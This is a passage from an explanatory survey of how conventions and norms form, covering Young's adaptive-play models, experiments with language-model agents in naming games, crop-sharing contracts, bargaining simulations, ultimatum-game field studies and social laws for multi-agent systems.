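The two accounts also differ in how agents react to change. If the owners announce that every agent will write "cycle" from Monday, agents with the expectations Lewis describes switch on Monday, while agents that only copy old entries keep writing "bike" until someone rewrites enough of the list.

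### How a population settles

In 1993 the economist Peyton Young showed how a population can settle on a convention when each agent looks at only a few recent cases. In his model, *adaptive play*, randomly chosen agents meet in each period. Each draws a random sample of recent plays and usually makes the choice that would do best against that sample, but occasionally makes a mistake.

Suppose the record holds the last ten labels, each agent looks at three of them, and agents gain equally from matching on either word. The best reply is whichever word appears at least twice in the sample. If six of the ten labels are "bike", 80 of the 120 possible samples contain at least two of them, so an agent writes "bike" with probability 2/3. If eight are "bike", the probability is 112/120, or 93%. A lead therefore tends to grow. Once all ten labels are "bike", only mistakes can disturb the convention.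 One mistaken "cycle" has no effect, because no sample can contain two. With two mistakes in the record, one sample in fifteen contains both, and an agent who draws such a sample writes "cycle".

If one word is better, mistakes also affect which convention lasts. Suppose a match on "bike" is worth 3 points and a match on "cycle" is worth 1. An agent that finds a single "bike" among its three labels expects 1 point from writing "bike" and 2/3 of a point from writing "cycle", so it writes "bike". One mistake can therefore start the population moving from "cycle" to "bike", while starting a move from "bike" to "cycle" takes three. If agents err once in a hundred times, three given agents all err about once in a million. Young proved that as mistakes become rarer, a population with two such conventions spends almost all its time on the one that takes more mistakes to leave.

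Young's agents respond to payoffs, so they are short-sighted maximisers. But when both words have the same payoff, the best reply to a sample is its most common word, and an agent that copies the majority out of habit behaves identically. The two kinds of agent behave differently only when the payoffs differ. Copiers would hold on to a "cycle" convention with a payoff of 1 as firmly as to a "bike" convention with a payoff of 3. Norm-following agents can therefore coordinate as well as maximisers when the options are equally good, but they are less likely to leave a poor convention for a better one.

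### Language models in the naming game

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tests whether language-model agents settle on conventions. The agents played the *naming game*, in which they meet in random pairs and each tries to pick the same name as its partner.

Each population had 24 agents, all running on the same model. In each pair, both agents chose one of ten letters, and each gained 100 points if their choices matched or lost 50 if they did not. An agent saw its last five interactions, including its partners' choices, and a list of the letters in a new random order each time. The prompt described a two-player game in which the agent's goal was to maximise its own points. It did not mention a population, so no agent had a reason to care whether the whole population agreed.

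In populations of each of the four models, three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every agent ended up using the same letter. All but the oldest model, Llama 2, agreed within 15 rounds of play across the population. Agents also reached agreement in populations of 200, and with all 26 letters to choose from. With the whole alphabet, populations always settled on "A", a focal point in Schelling's sense, which individual agents overwhelmingly picked before they had any history. When "A" was not among the ten letters available, Claude and Llama 2 agents had no detectable favourite on their first move, and the population had to find one through play.

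Even so, some letters won more often than others. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a simpler game with only Q and M. In 10,000 first moves, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with having no preference. They nearly always repeated a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. By their third interaction they chose M 56% of the time, because they responded differently to histories that were identical except for swapped letters. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, while one that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45% of the time. Further play amplified the difference.

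Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias without individual bias. But the agents were unbiased only on their first move. Their responses to experience were already biased, and testing an agent that has no experience cannot reveal this.

Ashery and colleagues measured how firmly populations hold a convention by filling every agent's memory with one letter and then adding *committed* agents that always played the other. When the committed agents reach a *critical mass*, everyone else adopts their letter. The threshold was 25% in similar experiments with people, but here it ranged from 2% for Llama 3, a single agent among 48, to 67% for Llama 2. Overturning a letter that populations favoured took more committed agents than overturning the other one. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter even without committed agents. General conformity to that letter did not sustain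 itself, so it was hardly a convention in Lewis's sense.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, looked for the rule behind such choices, using agents that ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Under *reinforcement learning*, an agent prefers whatever has earned it the most points per try. Under *fictitious play*, it makes the best reply to its partners' recent choices, much as in Young's model. If a share *b* of the partners it remembers chose a letter, the expected score from choosing that letter is

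100*b* − 50(1 − *b*) = 150*b* − 50.

Fictitious play fit the agents' choices well, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert conclude that the agents act on beliefs about their partners. But the score depends only on *b*, so the rule always selects the letter that partners used most. An agent that copied the most common precedent, with no beliefs about its partner, would fit the rule equally well. The result is therefore consistent with both Lewis's account and Millikan's. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also told their agents to maximise points, as Ashery and colleagues had, so neither study shows how agents would coordinate without that instruction.

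### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suggested instead that an agent that recognises the game may just be reproducing published results, since the scientific literature on coordination games is probably in the models' training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the game resembled, what to do after a success and how it would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but they were less reliable at predicting that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation code keeps only the last matched word, which makes later matches on that word more likely.

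The original team, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, answered both points in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They argued that the updating rule is a standard part of the naming game and treats all names alike. They also asked the models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and the models answered "one player" every time. The best plan against one player is to stick with the first letter that works. In a population, this would prevent agreement, because different pairs first match on different letters. But the agents in the experiment were more flexible. A Llama 3.1 agent that had matched on Q and then met a partner playing M switched to M 94% of the time. Flint Ashery and colleagues add that knowing the game does not explain which letter wins, why a committed minority can overturn a letter that works, or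 why Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandon a working letter unprompted.

The reply is convincing about these details, which an agent could not have looked up. It does not show that the models would match each other's choices without training on text about people doing so. For an agent that completes patterns, that training is part of how it coordinates. Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge that people are similar, since research has found that economics students are more likely to reach equilibrium in coordination games.

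### Population size and network shape

Querying a model for every move is too expensive with thousands of agents. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) instead recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word in a pair after every possible short history. Simulated agents then drew their choices from these probabilities. The study used eleven word pairs, such as "her" and "his".

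Interaction could strengthen agents' initial preference, reverse it, or create one where they had none. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". As population size increased, a larger share of populations settled on the same word, until every population that reached agreement chose it. The size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

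In a small population, a few chance matches early on can carry everyone to either word. In a large one, chance matches in opposite directions cancel out, so a slight lopsidedness in how agents respond to their histories decides the outcome. For very large populations, Flint and colleagues leave chance out altogether. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting one in state *j*. Then

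d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The first term removes agents that leave state *k*, and the sum adds those that enter it. Nothing in the equation is random, so populations with the same starting conditions reach the same outcome.

In these simulations, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed agents with the same choice probabilities on networks where they could meet only their neighbours. With four neighbours each, some populations took twelve times as long to agree. The same word usually won on every network, in 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair. But GPT-4o populations of 100,000 always settled on "she" when any agent could meet any other, and always on "he" when each agent had four neighbours.

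The network also affects how easily a committed group succeeds. In networks where a few agents have far more contacts than the rest, Passaro and colleagues found a median critical mass of 3% if the committed agents took the best-connected positions, 16% if their positions were random, and 35% if they took the least connected ones. Some networks don't produce a single shared convention. In clustered networks of 16 agents, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that rival letters tended to coexist, and that a longer memory made the groups settle into this division sooner.

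Tipping a population from one convention to another can also take a much smaller committed group than tipping it back. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) calculated the critical mass in both directions for every pair among eight labels for emotions. In one DeepSeek population, a committed group of 3% could move everyone from one label to another, but moving them back required more than 63%. For another pair, the figures were 21% and 29%. One label gave way to another with no committed agents, and no committed group of any size could reverse the change. A convention's stability therefore depends on the alternative it faces, which an adversary could exploit.

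This study used small open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models. Ashery and colleagues did find asymmetric thresholds in models with 70 billion parameters.

### Three tests for a norm

If large populations always end up with the same word, it is unclear whether they have a convention at all. In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) propose tests that could settle such cases using behaviour alone. They argue that a definition based on human psychology would overlook norms that machines sustain by other means. They define a norm as a socially maintained regularity that is one of several the community could have reached. Norms in this sense are therefore arbitrary in much the same way as Lewis's conventions.

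The test of *regularity* is whether behaviour becomes more uniform across the population. The test of *social maintenance* is whether the regularity disappears when agents can no longer reward or punish each other. A regularity that persists may still count if the same community maintained it earlier. Social maintenance requires agents to act as if they have something at stake, and to be able to influence each other and affect one another's stakes. Animals that all drink from the only pool in a dry landscape fail the test of social maintenance, because the landscape alone explains their behaviour.

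To test for *multiple equilibria*, one runs a system repeatedly from similar starting conditions and checks whether it settles on different regularities. Crop-sharing contracts in India meet this test, since a survey of over 300 villages found that almost everyone in a village used the same terms, but that the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. The race between high-frequency trading firms does not meet it, because although each firm's speed affects its rivals' profits, this pressure always leads towards the highest speed that technology allows. Between Chicago and New York, a dedicated cable cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. Anagnou and Salge call a regularity *social scaffolding* if agents maintain it socially but it has only one possible outcome.

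| Case | Regularity | Social maintenance | Multiple equilibria | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at the only pool | yes | no | not needed | environmental scaffolding |
| Race for trading speed | yes | yes | no | social scaffolding |
| Naming game, 24 agents | yes | yes | yes, weakly | norm |
| Naming game, above the threshold size | yes | yes | no | social scaffolding |

In Ashery and colleagues' populations of 24, agents come to use the same letter, they can raise or lower each other's scores, and different runs end with different letters. Anagnou and Salge say the behaviour passes this last test only weakly, because some letters win much more often than others. In populations large enough that one option always wins, the behaviour fails the test. In some of these cases, the other option would also be stable if a population already used it. Anagnou and Salge do not count this as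 a second equilibrium, because no population that starts from similar conditions ever reaches it.

By this verdict, an agent in a population of 50 and an agent in one of 50,000 may respond to every history in exactly the same way, yet only the first would be following a norm. Lewis's conditions require only that another regularity could have served, so they would treat the two agents alike whenever the other word would also be stable. The two accounts differ on what it means to say that a convention could have been otherwise. Anagnou and Salge's reading is stricter, but an experimenter can check whether a convention meets it by running the population again and seeing whether the result changes.

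They also point out that the experimenters set the stake themselves by offering points in the prompt. The naming games show that language models can sustain a norm when they have points to gain, but not what the same models would treat as the stake when a firm only asks them to get a good deal.

### Convention or shared training

Agents can also behave alike without having influenced each other. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2025) in which a model read that several other participants had given the same wrong answer, and in many cases gave up its own correct one. The participants were only lines of text and could not reward or punish anyone. People in the communities whose writing the model learned from had maintained conformity by reacting to each other's behavior, but copies of the model had never done this. Anagnou and Salge call this kind of conformity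 an *emulated regularity*.

Suppose every agent on the stock list is a copy of the same model and writes "bike" from the first day. The list would look the same if the agents had a convention, but the difference matters when a new partner arrives. In Flint and colleagues' simulations, Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although single agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences. Two firms whose agents always agree internally could therefore fail to coordinate when they first deal with each other. Their agents would need to build shared precedents. These studies don't show how quickly that would happen, because every population in them used a single model.

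Replacing the model has a similar effect. If the agents agree only because of shared training, a new version may use a different word. Agents that follow the existing entries keep using the same word. The owners can also change a convention by changing the precedents or what the agents expect of each other. However, if training favours one word strongly enough, the agents may drift back to it, as Llama 3.1 populations did.

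Shared training can still be a good way to coordinate. Schelling's respondents also relied on a shared background, and two strangers with one chance to meet have nothing else to rely on.

Changing a single agent's precedents to test whether it follows convention could miss the effect of shared training. Llama 3.1 agents whose only two interactions had been matches on the same letter repeated that letter about 99% of the time, whichever letter it was. They followed precedent in this test, yet populations of them still favoured the letter M. The influence of training appeared only when many agents with mixed histories interacted.

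## How norms divide a surplus

Unlike the agents labelling stock, a buyer and a seller prefer different conventions. They can still settle on a price if a norm specifies one that each expects the other to accept.

Suppose people in a town customarily sell used bicycles for half the price of a new one, and a new one costs 120. The seller's agent asks for 60 because it expects the buyer's agent to pay that, and the buyer's agent offers 60 because it expects the seller's agent to refuse less. Either would risk losing the sale by holding out for a better price, so neither haggles. If the custom were two-fifths of the new price, similar expectations would keep the price at 48.

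In *The Economics of Convention*, Young (1996) argues that conventions matter to the economy because they save the cost of negotiating. In *Social Norms*, Young (2007) explains that a norm also requires people to expect the same division. If two people can keep a dollar by agreeing how to divide it, demands of 43 and 57 cents are in equilibrium, but other people would expect an equal split. Young cites experiments in which pairs had to agree how to divide a pile of chips or lose it. Most pairs split the chips equally when a chip was worth the same to both players. Disagreements became much more common when a chip was worth more to one of them, because splitting the chips equally and splitting the money equally were then both natural choices.

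### Crop-sharing contracts

Under a crop-sharing contract, a tenant farms someone else's land in return for a fixed fraction of the harvest. These contracts are common partly because they spread the loss when a harvest fails, but that risk does not determine the fraction. Anagnou and Salge cite an Indian survey, from Young's 1996 article, in which nearly everyone in a village used the same terms. A landlord and a tenant there had little to bargain over, though a similar pair in another village might take a different share for granted.

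Villages that look similar may still differ in something the survey missed. Data from Illinois allow a closer check because they include a rating of each farm's soil. In *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, Young and Burke (2000) analysed 935 crop-sharing contracts from a 1995 survey of tenants. Although a contract could set any percentage, and a different one for each crop, almost all of them applied a single share to every crop, and the tenant's share was nearly always one of three fractions.

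| Tenant's share | North (781 farms) | South (142 farms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94.8% | 14.0% |
| 3/5 | 2.3% | 31.0% |
| 2/3 | 1.7% | 53.5% |

Land in the north is more productive on average, so a tenant there can earn as much from a smaller share. But soil also varies within each region, and the best farms in a county are often nearly twice as productive as the worst. If each landlord and tenant negotiated a share to suit their own farm, shares would vary within a county too. But in Tazewell County, in the north, almost every farm used one half whatever its soil. Farms with equally good soil in different regions often used different shares.

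Young and Burke looked for signs of competition behind the uniform shares. Other terms of the contract could make up for differences in land, but they hardly vary either. Tenants nearly always supply the machinery, and the parties usually either split the cost of seed and fertiliser equally or leave it to the tenant. Part of the tenants' larger share in the south does cover higher costs. Of 755 tenants on half shares, 748 paid for half the seed, while 85 of the 89 on two-thirds shares paid for all of it. But neighbouring farms tend to have the same seed arrangement as well as the same share, so the seed arrangement can't offset differences in their soil.

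Wages are lower in the south, so they can't explain why tenants there get more. The best farms don't seem to attract the best farmers either, since output rises no faster with soil quality than it did on the test plots that researchers used to rate the soil.

The custom gives tenants on better land a higher income. On a half share, a tenant gets 35 an acre from land that yields 70, and 50 from land that yields 100, for the same work. In standard theory, the extra 15 would go to the landlord, who could offer a smaller share and still find a tenant. In a companion paper, *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts* (2000), Burke and Young found that tenants' net returns did rise sharply with the quality of the land.

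They explain the pattern with a model in which landlords want both a high rent and a contract like their neighbours', so a landlord is more likely to choose a contract the more rent it brings and the more neighbours use it. They illustrate this with an imaginary state where an acre yields 85, 70 or 60 depending on the soil, and tenants can earn 32 elsewhere. If shares come in steps of 10%, a landlord who ignores the neighbours offers the tenant 40% on the best soil, 50% on the medium soil and 60% on the poorest, which is the least a tenant will accept on each.

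The north of this state has only the best and middling soils, and the south only the middling and poorest. When landlords give their neighbours' contracts moderate weight, simulations settle on 50% in most of the north and 60% in most of the south. The two customs persist even when landlords give their neighbours more weight, because only farms near the border have neighbours with a different contract, while every northern landlord would lose rent by moving to 60%.

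The survey recorded each farm's county but not its exact location, so Young and Burke could not measure how strongly neighbours influence each other. The fractions are still good evidence of a norm. As Young (2015) points out in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, it would be a strange coincidence if some unobserved economic cause produced exactly one half in one region and two-thirds in another.

### Which splits last

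In 1993 Young proposed a model of how such customs form and which survive. The model extends adaptive play, in which agents respond to samples of recent cases, to two populations with opposed interests.

1. In each period, a randomly chosen landlord and tenant meet to divide a harvest.
2. Each looks at a random sample of the demands that the other side made in the last *m* periods.
3. Each treats this sample as a forecast and makes the demand with the highest expected payoff.
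4. With a small probability *ε*, an agent makes a random demand instead.
5. If the two demands add up to no more than the harvest, both sides get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

Suppose landlords have demanded two-thirds and tenants one-third in every bargain on record. Every sample of the record then shows the same demands, so each side's best reply is to repeat its own, and the custom continues. Only mistakes can end it, and some customs take more mistakes to end than others.

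Young's 2007 article gives a simplified example with three possible contracts, in which both sides get nothing unless they name the same one. The last column shows how many mistakes are enough to end each custom if agents look at 24 recent choices.

| Customary contract | Landlord gets | Tenant gets | Mistakes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 of 24 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 10 of 24 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 5 of 24 |

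When A is customary and five of the 24 landlords in a tenant's sample have mistakenly named C, the tenant names C, because its expected payoff is 25/24, compared with 19/24 for A. When B is customary, it takes ten such mistakes, since nine make B and C equally attractive (15 × 3 = 9 × 5). Lopsided customs are easier to upset because someone who gets little from a custom has little to lose by trying something else. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time at the compromise, B.

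Landlords end contract A by mistakenly naming the contract that is worst for them, which may seem odd because people are more likely to deviate in their own favour. If people only ever deviate in their own favour, ending A takes 16 mistakes out of 24 and ending B takes 19. The compromise still lasts longest, but by a smaller margin.

Young found that the most durable split is close to Nash's solution when agents can choose from a full range of demands and both sides draw samples of equal size. Over time, Young's agents reach about the same division as Nash's fully informed bargainers, though all they know about the other side is a few of its past demands.

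A side whose members see fewer cases gets less, because a few high demands from the other side make up a large part of a small sample and lead an agent to lower its own demand. Young reports an experiment by Gallo that supports this prediction. Six people acting as buyers repeatedly divided 17 units with a programmed seller, which made its best reply to a sample of their past demands. In 11 of 13 trials the buyers settled on a common demand, which ranged from 9 to 14 units. Buyers who each learned about the seller's demands from four neighbours asked for about 10% more than those in a star-shaped network, where five of the six had only one neighbour.

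All of these norms left the program with less than half. The buyers knew how it chose, which may have helped them. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, had pointed out that an agent facing opponents who reply to the record could gain by anticipating their replies and responding to them.

As with the stock labels, agents that only copy precedent would behave differently. Tenants who name A because tenants always name A will keep doing so no matter how many landlords name C by mistake, so a lopsided custom would last as well among them as a compromise. The tendency towards compromise in Young's model therefore depends on agents noticing when they could do better.

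### Agreement on unequal terms

In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) asked whether unequal terms could become customary between agents who, unlike landlords and tenants, do not differ in role or in any other relevant way. In their simulations, each of two agents demands 30, 50 or 70 parts of a 100-part pie.

| | 30 | 50 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
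| **30** | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **50** | 50, 30 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **70** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Each agent remembers what its recent opponents demanded and usually makes the best reply to those demands. If agents can't tell each other apart, the equal split is the only custom that sustains itself. A population can also get stuck for a long time in what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, where agents have learned to demand 70 or 30 percent of the surplus but not 50. When two agents both demand 70 percent, they get nothing, and when both demand 30 percent, 40 percent goes unclaimed. On average, each agent gets about a quarter of the surplus.

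Axtell and colleagues then gave half the agents a dark tag and half a light one. The tags had no effect on payoffs or ability, but agents remembered dark and light opponents separately. Some runs still led to equal splits among all agents. In another, after 225 periods, agents split the pie equally with their own colour, but dark agents demanded 70 from light ones, who demanded 30. Chance encounters had led agents of both colours to expect this, and each later meeting confirmed it.

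No agent in this population can do better by changing its own demand. A light agent that asks a dark one for half gets nothing unless the dark agent mistakenly demands 50 or less, which happens about 13% of the time. Agents in these runs remembered 20 opponents, so asking for 50 is better than asking for 30 only if at least 13 of the 20 dark agents a light agent remembers made that mistake. The chance of this for a given light agent is about one in eight million.

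This convention does well on the usual tests of coordination, since nearly every meeting ends in a deal and none of the pie is wasted. But dark agents get more than twice as much as light ones solely because of their colour. A norm can therefore produce reliable agreement and still be unfair. An agent that bases its demands on past deals would continue such a custom even if nobody intended it to discriminate, and its principal would not notice the unfairness from a high rate of successful deals.

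Axtell and colleagues also showed that the equal split is the most stable outcome in the very long run if mistakes are rare, memories are long and the population is much larger than an agent's memory. But agents may take too long to reach an equal split for this to matter. Even with only ten agents of each colour, each remembering ten encounters, moves from unequal to equal terms were so rare that the team did not try to measure how long they took.

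The origin of the inequality depends on how the agents learn. In the version in *Persistence of discrimination* (Weisbuch, 2017), agents ignore what opponents did and keep a running score of the profit each of their own demands has brought, weighting recent profits more heavily. They then favour the demands with the highest scores. Weisbuch concludes that this model explains how existing discrimination strengthens and persists, rather than how classes emerge in a population without them. In both models, unequal terms persist once established.

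### Offers in small-scale societies

Unlike simulated agents, whose customs all develop in the simulation, people bring customs with them. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) uses the *ultimatum game* to study how people's customs differ. A proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps their part, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. If both players care only about money, the responder accepts any positive offer, and the proposer, knowing this, offers as little as possible.

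Twelve field researchers ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The stake was worth a day or two's wages, and most participants did not know whom they were playing with. The researchers excluded anyone who seemed not to understand the rules. The average offer in each society ranged from 26% to 58% of the stake, and the highest was among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia. In industrial societies the average is typically about 44%.

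| Group | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza (small camp), Tanzania | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Ache, Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 |

Fear of refusal doesn't fully explain the offers. The researchers estimated which offer would have earned proposers the most in some of the groups, and in all of these except the Hadza, proposers offered more than that on average. The Tsimane refused nothing, yet their most common offer was half. But proposers didn't know the refusal rates in advance, so some may have offered more because they wrongly expected a low offer to be refused.

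Groups offered more if they traded more in markets and if they relied more on cooperation to make a living. Together, rankings on these two dimensions accounted for 68% of the variation in groups' average offers. That figure is only a rough guide because it comes from fewer than 20 groups. Age, sex and relative wealth did not help predict what individuals offered.

Henrich and colleagues suggest that participants asked what familiar situation an unfamiliar game resembled, then did what would be appropriate there. This is close to the logic of appropriateness. The Au and Gnau refused offers of more than half about as often as low ones. In their societies, accepting a large gift makes the receiver subordinate and creates a debt the giver can call in at any time. Ache hunters leave their catch at the edge of camp for others to find and share out, and 94% of Ache proposers offered more than 40%.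 Many Hadza hunters share meat reluctantly, for fear of gossip and ostracism, and Hadza players made low offers and often refused them.

The researchers drew these parallels after seeing the results, which makes them less convincing than predictions would have been. But some Orma participants in Kenya drew a parallel themselves. When they played a different game, in which each player could contribute to a common pool, they quickly named it after *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for schools and roads. The Orma contributed an average of 58% of their stake.

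### A taste for fairness or a rule of conduct

Economists can accommodate these results by adding fairness to the utility function. Henrich and colleagues think that the rational-actor framework can stay if economists accept that people care about more than their own money, and that everyday life shapes their preferences. In a well-known version from 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt subtract a penalty for inequality. If a player gets *x* and the other gets *y*, the player's utility is

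*x* − *α*(*y* − *x*) if the other gets more, and

*x* − *β*(*x* − *y*) if the player does.

Suppose *α* is 1 and the stake is 100. Accepting an offer of 30 gives the responder 30 − 40 = −10, which is worse than the 0 from refusing. Accepting 40 gives 40 − 20 = 20. This responder refuses anything below a third of the stake, as many people do.

The formula fits the Au and Gnau less well. An offer of 60 puts the responder 20 ahead, so refusing is better only if *β* is more than 3. Such a person would give up three units of money to reduce their own advantage by one. A modeller could instead add a dislike of being in debt, but would have to know the local norm about gifts to think of adding it.

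In a 1989 article on social norms and economic theory, the social theorist Jon Elster argued that rational people look ahead to the results of their actions, while norms tell people what to do either unconditionally or in response to what has already happened. He therefore rejected the idea that following a norm is a way of pursuing an outcome. He also argued that emotions help to sustain norms, and Young cites him as saying that breaking a norm can trigger shame or guilt even if nobody else would punish it.

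In *Fair and Impartial Spectators in Experimental Economic Behavior* (2014), the economists Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson draw on Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* to reach a similar view. They interpret laboratory results in terms of the conventions that govern how people treat each other in personal exchange. On this view, a proposer who offers half is following a convention and need not prefer equal payoffs.

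The two views make different predictions when the situation changes but the available payoffs do not. If people care only about how much each player ends up with, a responder should treat an offer of 20 out of 100 the same way however the game began. If people follow rules of conduct, the same offer may be an insult in one situation and acceptable in another.

Smith and Wilson (2017), in *Equilibrium Play in Voluntary Ultimatum Games*, tested a change of this kind by letting the responder opt out, which the ordinary game doesn't allow. If the responder opted out, both players got just $1. A responder who chose to play faced the same options as in the ordinary game. Yet players often behaved as theory predicts for people who care only about money, which they seldom do in the ordinary game. The idea for the experiment came from Adam Smith's principle that nobody can extort beneficence by force.

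If people cared only about final payoffs, we would not expect this difference. But a rule of conduct may not be the cause. The responders who chose to play may have been those who minded unequal splits least, and by giving up a certain $1, they also signalled that they would accept an offer only slightly above it. Comparing the same people in both versions would show how much of the difference comes from who chooses to play.

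A modeller could also write a utility function that depends on whether the responder chose to play but, as with the compliance function, would have to consult the norm to do so. Fehr and Schmidt's formula avoids this only if the same values of *α* and *β* work in many different situations.

### Disputes over which standard applies

People also argue about whether a split is right. Since the 1980s, French economists and sociologists in a school called the *economics of convention* have studied the shared standards people use in these arguments. In *On Justification* (1991), the sociologist Luc Boltanski and the economist Laurent Thévenot describe six standards of worth, which they drew from classic works of political philosophy and compared with modern business handbooks. A tenant asking for a larger share of the crop could appeal to any of the six.

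| Standard | What gives worth | The tenant's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Market | what others will pay | Another landowner has offered me more. |
| Industrial | efficiency | Yields have risen since I took over. |
| Domestic | tradition and personal ties | My family has farmed this land for three generations. |
| Civic | equality and the common interest | Every tenant in the county should have the same terms. |
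| Fame | public recognition | Customers ask for this corn by my name. |
| Inspired | creativity | I invented the way we grow it. |

If the landlord accepts efficiency as the standard, the two may still disagree about whether the tenant or the weather raised the yield. They can investigate this by comparing the harvest with those of nearby farms. But if the landlord replies that tenants in the county have always received half, better measurements won't help, because the two disagree about whether efficiency or tradition should decide the share. Boltanski and Thévenot describe several ways to end such a dispute. For example, the parties may agree to let one standard decide, or reach a compromise that draws on both without establishing which is right.

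Young's agents can't have this argument because they exchange demands without giving reasons. Boltanski and Thévenot's scheme covers the reasons, but it doesn't predict which share the parties will agree on or how long it will last. It may partly explain why a share of one half is so durable in northern Illinois. A landlord can accept that share because it is traditional and a tenant because it is equal treatment, so they may never find out that they disagree about the standard.

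## Roles, obligations and institutions in multi-agent systems

The customs of landlords and tenants grew out of many separate bargains. Computer scientists who build groups of robots or software agents can instead write the norms before the agents meet.

### Social laws

In the early 1990s, a project at Stanford aimed to fill a new building with about a hundred mobile robots, programmed by different members of the department. If two robots met head-on in a corridor, they could stop and negotiate who moves aside, or ask a central controller. With a hundred robots, either method would mean constant interruptions. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed a *social law* instead, such as a rule that every robot keeps to the right. If every programmer obeys the law and assumes the others do too, the robots pass each other without exchanging a message.

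Formally, a social law is a list of pairs, each containing an action and the condition under which no agent may take it. Stricter laws make it easier for agents to predict each other but leave them fewer plans to choose from.

Shoham and Tennenholtz showed this trade-off on an *n*-by-*n* grid. Their strictest law sends all the robots around a single loop through every square. They never collide, but on a ten-by-ten grid, a robot needs 99 steps to reach the square just behind it. Under a looser law, main routes alternate in direction like one-way streets, robots cross junctions in order of arrival, and special rules apply in the blocks between. If the robots can see one square away and are few relative to the size of the grid, a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes at most about *t* + 2*n*, so a trip of *n* steps can take up to about three times as long.

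A designer can accidentally make a law too strict. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, therefore looked for laws that let all agents achieve their goals but constrain them as little as possible, so that an agent can change its plans when its tasks or abilities change.

A law can save effort in bargaining without fixing the price. Suppose sellers in an online market may not withdraw an offer within a day of making it. A buyer's agent that is offered a bicycle for 60 can ask someone to check the brakes before it accepts, without negotiating for extra time.

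### Who makes the agents obey

Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, objected that social laws assume a designer who controls every agent and builds it to obey. An agent might do better by breaking a law that everyone else obeys. This objection applies to the one-way routes but not to keeping right. A robot can save time by going two squares the wrong way along an empty row, even though other robots' plans depend on nobody doing so, but a robot that switches to the left alone will crash.

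Zlotkin and Rosenschein wanted standards that separate, self-interested designers would choose to follow. Their standards include a recommended strategy that is a Nash equilibrium, so no designer gains by building an agent that behaves differently while the others follow the standard.

Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, accepted that obeying a law may be irrational when agents have different designers, and looked for laws that agents would have reason to keep. His agents compare actions only by their worst possible result. A law is *stable* if it guarantees each agent a required minimum, no forbidden action has a better worst case than the permitted ones while the other agent obeys, and all permitted actions guarantee an agent the same amount.

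Suppose a sweeping robot and a picking robot can each work in the north or south aisle of a warehouse. The sweeper finishes two jobs if they share an aisle and one if they don't. The picker finishes one job if they share an aisle and two if they don't. Either robot can instead cut across the aisles, which always leaves the other stuck. The robot that cuts across finishes three jobs if the other is in the north aisle, but it gets stuck too if the other is in the south aisle or also cutting across.

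| Sweeper \ Picker | North | South | Cut across |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **South** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Cut across** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Tennenholtz proved that stable laws exist in some situations where stable conventions do not. For example, no convention that assigns each robot an aisle is stable if one of them would always gain by switching. A law against cutting across can still be stable, because it guarantees each robot one job in either aisle, while a robot that breaks it risks finishing none.

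Other situations have no stable law. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a law that guarantees each player a payoff of 3 must forbid both from confessing, but a player who expects the other to obey can guarantee itself 4 by confessing.

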